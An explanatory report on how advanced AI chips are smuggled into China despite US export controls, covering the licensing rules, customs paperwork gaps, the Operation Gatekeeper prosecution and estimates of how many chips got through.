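# Can customs inspections and investigations of past declarations stop AI chips being smuggled into China?

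## What is controlled, and who checks it at the border?

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced processors, mostly Nvidia's, to buyers in China in breach of US export controls. The United States has restricted these sales since October 2022 to slow China's progress in advanced computing and its military uses. Chinese demand continued, and a grey market (trade in genuine chips outside the channels that the maker and regulators have authorised) grew to meet it. Much of that trade depends on diversion, the sending of goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or licensed. Customs services seem well placed to stop it because the chips have to cross a border, but how much they can do depends on what they can learn from the paperwork and whose law they enforce.

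### The goods

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Most of the restricted chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, that Nvidia has adapted for AI, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Buyers usually want them already built into servers, which are computers in metal cases, made to run in data centres. An AI server typically holds eight of these chips. A rack is a cabinet that holds servers, and Nvidia's recent racks contain 72 chips wired to work as one machine.

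An eight-chip server of the H100 generation weighs about 130 kilograms and has sold for about $300,000, or more than $2,000 a kilogram. Air freight costs a few dollars a kilogram, so flying the server adds well under one per cent to its price and is weeks faster than sending it by sea. Ten servers, worth about $3 million, fit on a few pallets. Hong Kong's airport alone handles more than ten thousand tonnes of cargo a day, much of it electronics.

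### The controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began requiring licences to send the most powerful chips to China. According to BIS's later summary, the rule also covered computers containing those chips, so building a chip into a server does not exempt it. Nvidia's A100 and H100 fell under the rule, and Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. The main change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), was a slower link between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.

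BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by changing its main test to total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800, and a slower link no longer exempted a chip. The H100 does roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400 but fast memory, making it good at running trained models.

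In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, and sales stopped. (The Congressional Research Service's table dates this to May, but cites an Nvidia filing from April.) Three months later the administration reversed itself (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*). In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

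On December 8, 2025, President Trump made a larger concession, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this policy, effective January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

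An applicant must certify that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to US customers for use in the United States, that these shipments will not delay American orders, and that the Chinese recipient will screen its own users. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from each batch before export.

Until late 2026 the law was much looser on sales to the countries that diverted chips tend to pass through. In January 2025 the Biden administration had proposed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and did not enforce it from then on, though Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found it still formally on the books more than a year later. In practice, a genuine Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy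 restricted chips without a US licence. That changed on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS justified by the risk of diversion. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The same rule requires licences for chips in any data centre, wherever it is, that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

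At the end of 2026, an exporter can apply to send H200-class chips, and weaker ones such as the H20, from the United States to a customer in China. For Blackwell chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which works as a ban. It applies the same presumption to H200s sent to China from a third country and to H200s for Chinese-owned companies outside China. So an H200 bound for China can be licensable if it ships from California and effectively barred if it ships from Kuala Lumpur. A customs officer could not tell from the hardware which case applied.

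Fewer AI chips have been legally delivered to China than US approvals suggest. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Those approvals covered 21 applications up to May 11, 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026). Yet in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the quantity delivered was "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. One reason is that Beijing also restricts imports, admitting H200s only under case-by-case licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case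 import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November.

### One lawful shipment and its papers

Suppose an approved internet company in Shenzhen buys licensed H200 servers in the summer of 2026, and the shipment changes planes in Hong Kong.

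TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains that chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where they are subject to a 25% tariff. The government probably collects its share on import because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) handles the entry, and a laboratory then tests a sample of the chips.

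Before the servers leave, the exporter or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information, the US version of a customs declaration, through a government system called the Automated Export System. The filing gives the shipment's contents, tariff code, value, origin and recipient. When the system accepts the filing, it issues a transaction number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this number as proof of filing. The number does not show that anyone has physically inspected the shipment.

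The filing carries two codes. The tariff code, or HS code, is the international product number that customs services use to classify goods. Its first six digits mean the same thing nearly everywhere. Heading 8471 covers computers, 8473 covers parts for them and 8542 covers bare chips. An ordinary web server can share all six digits with a machine that holds eight H200s. The export control classification number does single out restricted chips, but it is a purely American code and Chinese import forms have no place for it. Both codes depend on the exporter's honesty. In a case against ALX Solutions, a California company, prosecutors allege that the defendants entered restricted chips as "EAR99", the category for low-technology goods that rarely need a licence.

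Two commercial documents travel with the goods. The invoice lists the seller, buyer and price. The air waybill, which is the carrier's document, lists the contents, sender and recipient. The servers only change planes in Hong Kong, so if one waybill covers the whole journey, customs there normally works from the carrier's cargo list rather than a full import declaration. In Shenzhen the importer or its broker files a declaration with China Customs, attaches the invoice and the import licence, and pays value-added tax.

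| Document | Who writes it | Which authority normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| US licence application, with end-user statement | Exporter | BIS and the agencies that review licences with it |
| US import entry | Importer or broker | CBP |
| US export filing | Exporter or forwarder | BIS, CBP and the Census Bureau |
| Commercial invoice | Seller | Customs at either end, with the declaration or on request |
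| Air waybill | Carrier or forwarder | Customs at each stop, often only as a line in the cargo list |
| Transit entry | Carrier or local agent | Customs in the transit place |
| Chinese import declaration | Importer or broker | China Customs |
| Warehouse receipts and serial-number lists | Recipient | Nobody, unless an investigator or auditor asks |

No authority routinely sees both the US export filing and the Chinese import declaration for a shipment. The two should agree on quantity, value and recipient if the shipment is lawful, but if it was diverted they would often conflict, or one of them would not exist. The US government keeps its export filings confidential for commercial and national-security reasons, and China does not share its import declarations with the US.

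The gap widens if a company in Malaysia takes delivery of the servers and then resells them, because the second leg gets a new invoice, a new waybill and perhaps a new description. Malaysian customs could in principle match what arrived against what left, but it would have to do so by company, date and weight, because serial numbers are not a standard field on customs forms. Many servers also never enter the United States. A server shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia is still subject to US export law, which applies to the goods wherever they are, but it generates no US export filing.

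More paperwork checks would be of limited help. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing random samples of chips through the whole chain of documents, but they rate the method's effectiveness as low because sellers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. They do expect it to work against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them would also require cooperation from foreign governments.

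### Three different offences

News reports tend to call all of this smuggling, but a single shipment can break three separate bodies of law.

Under US law, it is an offence to export restricted chips, re-export them from a third country, or transfer them to a new user within that country without the required licence. Lying in the export filing is also an offence. BIS imposes civil penalties, and the Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case the department announced in December 2025, a network allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips in American warehouses and declared them as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* values the goods at $160 million or more.

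**The transit country's permit law.** Customs officers in Malaysia, Singapore or Hong Kong enforce local law, not US law. Local law may require a permit for the same goods, or may not mention them. Malaysia has required a permit for AI chips of US origin since July 2025.

**Chinese customs law.** A false import declaration is an offence under Chinese law, whether or not the US restricts the chip's export. For example, an importer may understate the value to save tax, or declare AI servers as "computer components" to avoid questions. Making a false or incomplete customs declaration is called misdeclaration.

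Each offence can occur without the others. A Hong Kong trader who sends H100s to Shenzhen without a US licence, but describes them truthfully to Chinese customs, has broken US law but made no false declaration in China. An importer who brings in fully licensed H200s but declares half their value has broken only Chinese law. A Malaysian firm that ships chips to a buyer who needs no US licence, but skips the Malaysian permit, has broken only Malaysian law. China's customs service may therefore not stop shipments that break US law, because a smuggler can satisfy it by filling in the form honestly and paying the tax.

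The authorities also act at different times. Interception means stopping a shipment before it arrives. A post-clearance audit is a customs review of declarations and company records after the goods have left customs control. An end-use check is a visit or enquiry to confirm that the declared user has the exported goods and is using them as stated in the paperwork. ALX Solutions failed such a check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster. The Justice Department announced charges in August 2025 for exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022.

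## How do restricted chips reach buyers in China?

The smuggling networks in the main US prosecutions bought their chips from ordinary sellers. They set up or recruited companies to place the orders, told the sellers that the end user was in the United States or a permitted third country, and then sent the goods elsewhere. A chip can pass through half a dozen companies between its designer and a Chinese data centre, and several of them may never learn who the final customer is.

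### The distribution chain

Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and server builders such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo mount them in servers. The largest customers order directly from Nvidia or a server builder. Smaller ones buy from distributors, which hold stock, or from resellers further down the chain. Nvidia knows which server builder received a chip, and it often knows which data centre a very large order is for. When a reseller sells a few dozen servers, Nvidia may know the buyer only by a name that other companies have passed along.

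The exporter is mainly responsible for getting a licence. A server builder that sells to a company in Texas needs no licence and makes no export filing, because the servers have not left the country. It knows the customer's name and whatever the customer has told it about the end user. Lenovo sold the chips at the centre of Operation Gatekeeper. It told The Wire China, a news magazine, that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had lied about its identity and paperwork. The court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

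The true destination usually disappears from the record at the next link in the chain, the pass-through company, which buys chips in its own name and sends them on to a concealed buyer. It may be a shell with no staff or a real trading business with a profitable sideline. Its owner knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the declared end user is false. Earlier sellers have only the company's account of where the chips are going, and later shipping papers repeat that account or replace it with another.

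A pass-through company that exports the chips itself becomes responsible for getting a licence. If it only resells them inside the United States, its owner can still be guilty of smuggling. According to O'Neill (2025), *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's sworn statement in the Gatekeeper case, the offence covers anyone who buys, sells, conceals or helps to transport goods knowing that someone intends to export them illegally.

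That knowledge requirement protects most freight forwarders, the companies that arrange transport for others. A forwarder knows the addresses, the weight and the description that its client supplies. In Gatekeeper, an American logistics company received orders giving the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but no description of the contents, which O'Neill considered unusual. The company's representative had watched workers open the boxes and seen that the contents were marked "Nvidia", but that information did not reach the export filing.

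A broker in Hong Kong or mainland China finds the buyer, arranges payment and receives the goods. The broker knows the real customer, but is usually beyond the reach of American police. Chinese buyers can also change their names faster than regulators can list them. After the US restricted Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, some of its former executives formed a company called Nettrix. Within six months it was one of China's largest makers of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Nettrix was not on a blacklist at that time, so a seller's check would not have flagged it.

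### Operation Gatekeeper

The fullest public record of how the smuggling works comes from a case that prosecutors in Houston announced on December 8, 2025. President Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have admitted the core of this part of the case by pleading guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities.

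Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but the company was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying chips while operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It first placed a $10.8 million order for 60 H100 baseboards, the large circuit boards that each hold eight AI chips inside a server. That is about $22,500 a chip. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American, but The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that the buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

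In November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the goods and sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". A courier took the boards to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The description was false, but close enough to the truth that a quick look inside a box might not have exposed it.

A Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, was behind the next order. It wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February, and the shipment carried "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. (Covering Katy News gives the number as 32 chips. The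 Wire China's figure of 32 boards, which would hold 256 chips, fits the order better.)

Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, and CyberScoop reports that payments passed through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. According to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, the US Attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". The transfers roughly match the $53 million that Hao Global paid for chips, which suggests that its Chinese customers financed nearly all of its purchases.

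Those payments covered only about a third of the $160.8 million of chips that court papers show Hao Global bought or tried to buy. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News.

### The alleged relabelling

The rest of the account is based on allegations. Prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Houston judge delayed the trial in an Nvidia smuggling case, apparently theirs.

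After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu began sending chips to warehouses in the New York area. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired workers to visit these warehouses and cover the Nvidia labels and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", which agents believe is a made-up brand. They coordinated in an encrypted group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On April 29, 2025, one member reported finishing 60 units, apparently baseboards. At the price of Hao Global's first order, the hardware relabeled that day would be worth nearly $11 million.

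The export filings matched the new labels. From March 12 until at least May 13, a New York shipping company declared consignments as "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". It stated that no licence was required, left the export control number blank and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The exporter named in the filings was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Agents also found a bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the goods, for three pallets of "adapter groups" addressed to the Hong Kong logistics company.

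These declarations had been in the US government's system for up to two months, with a blank control number that O'Neill calls a known sign of concealment. Agents searched for them in May, after learning about the warehouse from people in the trade. The declarations were useful evidence once agents knew which company to look up, but nothing in the complaints suggests that anyone had flagged them before then.

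On May 10 agents interviewed the logistics company's representative, and on May 12 an undercover agent went to the New Jersey warehouse, where a worker said they were changing the labels for "export purposes". BIS removed the goods the next day. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the BIS agent's statement in Yuan's case, values them at about $30.3 million and lists 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards and 31 servers among them. Some had apparently come from a retailer in Massachusetts, and one invoice named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s. The warehouse was probably handling goods from more than one supplier.

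The owners apparently thought that the undercover agent had stolen the chips. One of them offered $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Fox alleges that Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The team checked the boxes against a list on May 27 and the money arrived. BIS agents were waiting when three lorries came for the goods the next morning.

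Yuan's associates then allegedly planned false records to make the shipment look lawful. They discussed which company should appear as the buyer and which contracts, purchase orders and invoices to create. According to one planning document, a Colorado shell company would not survive close scrutiny. The document included a suggestion to build the company a simple website. Draft end-user statements gave the purpose as "large-scale HPC [high-performance computing] simulations". Yuan worried in a voice message that the dates would not match and that the manipulation would be "quite obvious".

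That exchange matters for any later audit of company records. A complete file does not prove that a shipment was legitimate, because people can write the documents afterwards. But the new documents have to match bank transfers, delivery dates and warehouse records that those people do not control, and Yuan's reported doubts suggest that this is hard.

One smaller consignment shows how quickly a declared destination can change. In early June, agents found 85 A100 chips in a New Jersey warehouse, labelled as "contactor controllers" and packed for a company in Germany. Fox alleges that an employee of the Shenzhen technology company behind the network had registered the German company through a consulate in China. Within three days of the agents' visit, the same chips had a new booking to Taiwan, with a different exporter and an invoice for "PCIE modules", a general term for computer expansion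 parts. BIS stopped the shipment, which its agents could follow because an employee of Yuan's company was sending them photographs. A customs officer with only the paperwork would have seen a pallet of computer parts bound for Taipei.

### The main routes

Gatekeeper is the clearest example of direct export from the United States under a false description. This is a risky way to smuggle because the goods start in a country with active investigators and leave a US export filing. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that the scheme stood out because most people had expected the trade to run through Malaysia or Singapore. He asked how many more schemes like it there are, which cannot be determined from the public record. The method has not disappeared. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, with smuggling servers worth more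 than $300 million to China. They allege that he used both false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

In a second pattern, a company in Southeast Asia buys the chips and re-exports them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case from before the November 2026 licence rule, in which shipments to Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when they left. The false claim was that the goods would stay there, and to recognise it as false, a customs officer in California would have had to predict what the recipient would do next.

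This route suits very large orders. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, an early study of the trade, Grunewald and Aird (2023) described two ways of buying at scale in third countries. Smugglers could set up many shell companies that place small orders with distributors, or a few genuine cloud companies that order in bulk from Nvidia or a server builder. The cloud companies would face stricter vetting, but they could show that they had real customers and a real service. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling costs would reduce the computing power a Chinese buyer got for its money by about 20% with shell companies and about 3% with cloud companies. These estimates are rough and their error ranges overlap, but they help explain why smugglers would accept the stricter vetting.

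The sums in later cases fit that reasoning. Prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, of routing servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia in a $2.5 billion scheme, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The alleged sum is more than fifteen times Gatekeeper's headline figure. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleges, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), that the defendants acted partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers.

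The November 2026 rule removes the main legal advantage of this route. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers transfers within the five countries it names as well as exports to them, so one Malaysian company generally needs a US licence to resell restricted chips to another. A smuggler must now lie in a licence application, ship without a licence, pose as a buyer with an American parent company or use a country the rule doesn't name. US officials will have more to check before the goods leave, but they still won't see a resale inside Malaysia unless someone reports it.

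In the third pattern, smugglers move small consignments through Hong Kong. US chip controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping an H100 there without a licence already violates them. Loads can be very compact. The 85 A100s in the Gatekeeper case fitted into 26 boxes on one pallet, so each box held three or four chips, together worth about $25,000. A van could carry several such pallets to Shenzhen in an hour or two.

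There is much less evidence about how chips get from Hong Kong to buyers in mainland China than about the earlier legs of the route. US court papers describe how goods reach Hong Kong but seldom how they cross into the mainland, and a few boxes of chips are unlikely to attract a federal investigation. Small shipments would not supply a leading AI company, which needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Heim points out that they could still help research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters.

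Many cases combine these patterns. Hao Global's first shipment left the United States under a false description, was moved to another plane in Singapore and ended up in Hong Kong. In a Florida case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Janford Realtor, a property company that never took part in a property deal, bought the chips and that an electronics company in Alabama supplied them. Gerut reports that the goods travelled through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China before investigators disrupted two further exports.

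### Why sellers' checks miss diversion

Sellers of restricted chips are supposed to know their customers, so they compare names with government blacklists, ask who the end user is and look for warning signs such as an unlikely business or address. Grunewald and Aird's account of distribution helps explain why this often fails. Each company checks only its direct customer, and checks tend to be lighter for small orders through distributors than for bulk orders placed with Nvidia or a server builder. A smuggler can therefore split a large purchase among sellers who have no reason to share information about their customers, or build a business credible enough to pass the stricter checks.

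Grunewald told The Wire China that Nvidia could do "perfect due diligence" and still have its chips diverted if a server builder was careless. To Grunewald, many smugglers also seem to be opportunists, including owners of legitimate trading companies who discover how much money they can make reselling GPUs. A background check on such a company would find real customers and no earlier lawbreaking.

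Hao Global was easier to spot because it had done no business for a decade, worked from an empty office and ordered $10.8 million of chips as its first purchase. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence, but he exported them anyway. Lenovo calls its compliance programme rigorous and says that Hsu deceived it. Grunewald asks whether Lenovo should have done better. The question seems fair given these facts, since a visit to the office might have been enough to expose the deception.

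Sellers' checks sometimes work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes three people accused of trying to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. In October 2023, according to Gerut, one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which allegedly contained restricted chips. That order and a second one for 500 servers failed because of a seller's compliance controls. These buyers were not very careful. When one suggested in a WeChat message that they look for customers in China, another replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA".

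Even so, a seller's refusal stops only that order. Nothing in these accounts suggests that sellers must warn competitors about customers they turn away, and the buyer can return with a new company and a better website. The seller also has to decide before the goods move, but the diversion happens afterwards, often in a country where the seller has no staff.

### Which steps leave a customs record

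Customs services can act on declarations, cargo lists and goods that pass their officers, but much of the deception happens in sales offices, bank accounts and private warehouses. The table shows which steps in the routes described above customs could police and which need another kind of investigator.

| Step | Customs record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or servers enter the United States | Yes: import entry | Seller's order records |
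| Seller supplies a pass-through company in the same country | No | Invoice, end-user statement |
| Chinese buyer sends money to the pass-through company | No | Bank records |
| Workers relabel the goods in a warehouse | No | Delivery orders, messages, witnesses |
| Goods leave the United States | Yes: export filing, generally for goods worth $2,500 or more and for anything that needs a licence | Air waybill, forwarder's files |
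| Goods go straight from a factory in Taiwan to Southeast Asia | Yes, in Taiwan and the receiving country, but no US filing | Server builder's shipping records |
| Goods change planes in a transit place | Yes, though often only a line in the cargo list | Airline and forwarder records |
| One company resells to another within the transit country | No | Invoices, warehouse receipts |
| Goods leave the transit country for Hong Kong or mainland China | Yes, if someone declares them | Air waybill, new invoice |
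| Goods enter mainland China openly | Yes: Chinese import declaration | Importer's accounts |
| Someone carries goods into mainland China undeclared | No, unless an officer finds them | Messages, informants |
| Broker delivers the goods to a data centre | No | Serial-number lists, site visits |

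## How many chips get through?

Nobody counts smuggled chips as they enter China, so published totals are mostly extrapolations from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

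An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by its speed on 8-bit numbers. An A100 counts as about a third of one and a B200 as about two and a half. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 physical chips. The estimate covers only hardware inside China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centres, which was generally legal in that period.

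The count starts in 2024 because smuggling before then seems to have been small. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee reports no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Up to then, Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 legally. Industry sources told Allen that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

### The alleged cases

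Epoch AI estimates the total by two methods and averages the results. One method starts from diversion, the point at which chips leave the legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of those H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case involves about 141,000, and another 111,000 come from 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The Hao Global case involves only 1,776 chips.

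The list leaves out attempts that Epoch AI knows failed, but some of the remaining chips may not have reached China either. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went on to China, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. For Megaspeed, it has press reports but no indictment, so it allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It then subtracts roughly another 20%, because some of the reports and accusations will turn out to be wrong.

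That leaves an estimate of detected smuggling. To estimate all smuggling, Epoch AI divides this by a detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists have found out about.

### What the detection rate does to the answer

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on that rate. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the other ten cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting 20% for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000.

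| Assumed detection rate | Calculation | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 153,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 153,000 ÷ 0.25 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 153,000 ÷ 0.80 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full model runs many thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for every uncertain input. For the diversion method, the results have a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The three-line table nearly reproduces that interval, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could account for almost all of it. Lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 to the total, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only about 420,000.

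Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, whose detection rates it puts at 25% and 33%. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. Investigators who catch a repeat offender once can find the earlier shipments in the company's records, even if they intercepted none of them. Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 10% to 80% in its main text but puts the top at 60% in a note. At 60%, the simplified total would be 255,000.

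The analogy with tax evasion is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how much chip smuggling investigators detect. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much evasion it normally misses, and no one has published anything similar for AI chips. Tax inspectors can also demand suspects' books, whereas many chip brokers are in places where US investigators have no such power, which suggests a lower detection rate for chips. But a scheme that moves tens of thousands of chips needs many bank transfers, warehouses and employees, so it is harder to hide than one that moves sixty. If the largest schemes are the most likely to be discovered, investigators may know about a small share of smugglers but a much larger share of the smuggled chips.

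### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI's other method starts with evidence from the market inside China. Reselling US-restricted chips is not illegal there, so traders can advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and made direct contact with 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One described a single order of 2,000 chips.

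The method multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. It comes largely from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, or 1,565 chips a year. Multiplying the vendors by their yearly sales gives about 118,000 chips.

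Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these traders. Scaling up for the rest gives 144,000 chips. Epoch AI's own figure for 2024, which combines both methods, is 169,000. For 2025 it widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because there was less reporting, and allowed for some much larger vendors between April and July. Over the two years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

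Advertisements are poor evidence of how many chips are smuggled. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing matched these averages, the total would be about 100,000 chips. But Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fakes and that the biggest deals probably never appear online. Two traders could also be advertising the same servers.

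### Blending the two

Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Despite this weighting, the result of 660,000 is much closer to the resale figure, because both methods occasionally produce very large totals. If each method gave 300,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million with equal probability, each would have a median of 600,000, but the median of their averages would be 1.05 million, because a single very large draw from either method raises the average.

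Averaging also narrows the range. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone, because a low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher draw from the other. This narrowing assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, but five of the twelve cases appear in both methods, and both rely on some of the same reporters. If those reporters' sources exaggerated, both estimates would be too high. The true lower bound is therefore probably somewhat lower than Epoch AI's.

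### How far the other estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. In 2023, before reporters had found much large-scale smuggling, they forecast even odds that the 2024 total would exceed 12,500. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by an analyst at the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, starts from their estimate for 2024 and makes a separate one for 2025.

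| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,000 to 770,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
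| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the estimates convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk treats the 140,000 chips of 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which would reduce the total to 103,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwells, a larger share than in ChinaTalk's model.

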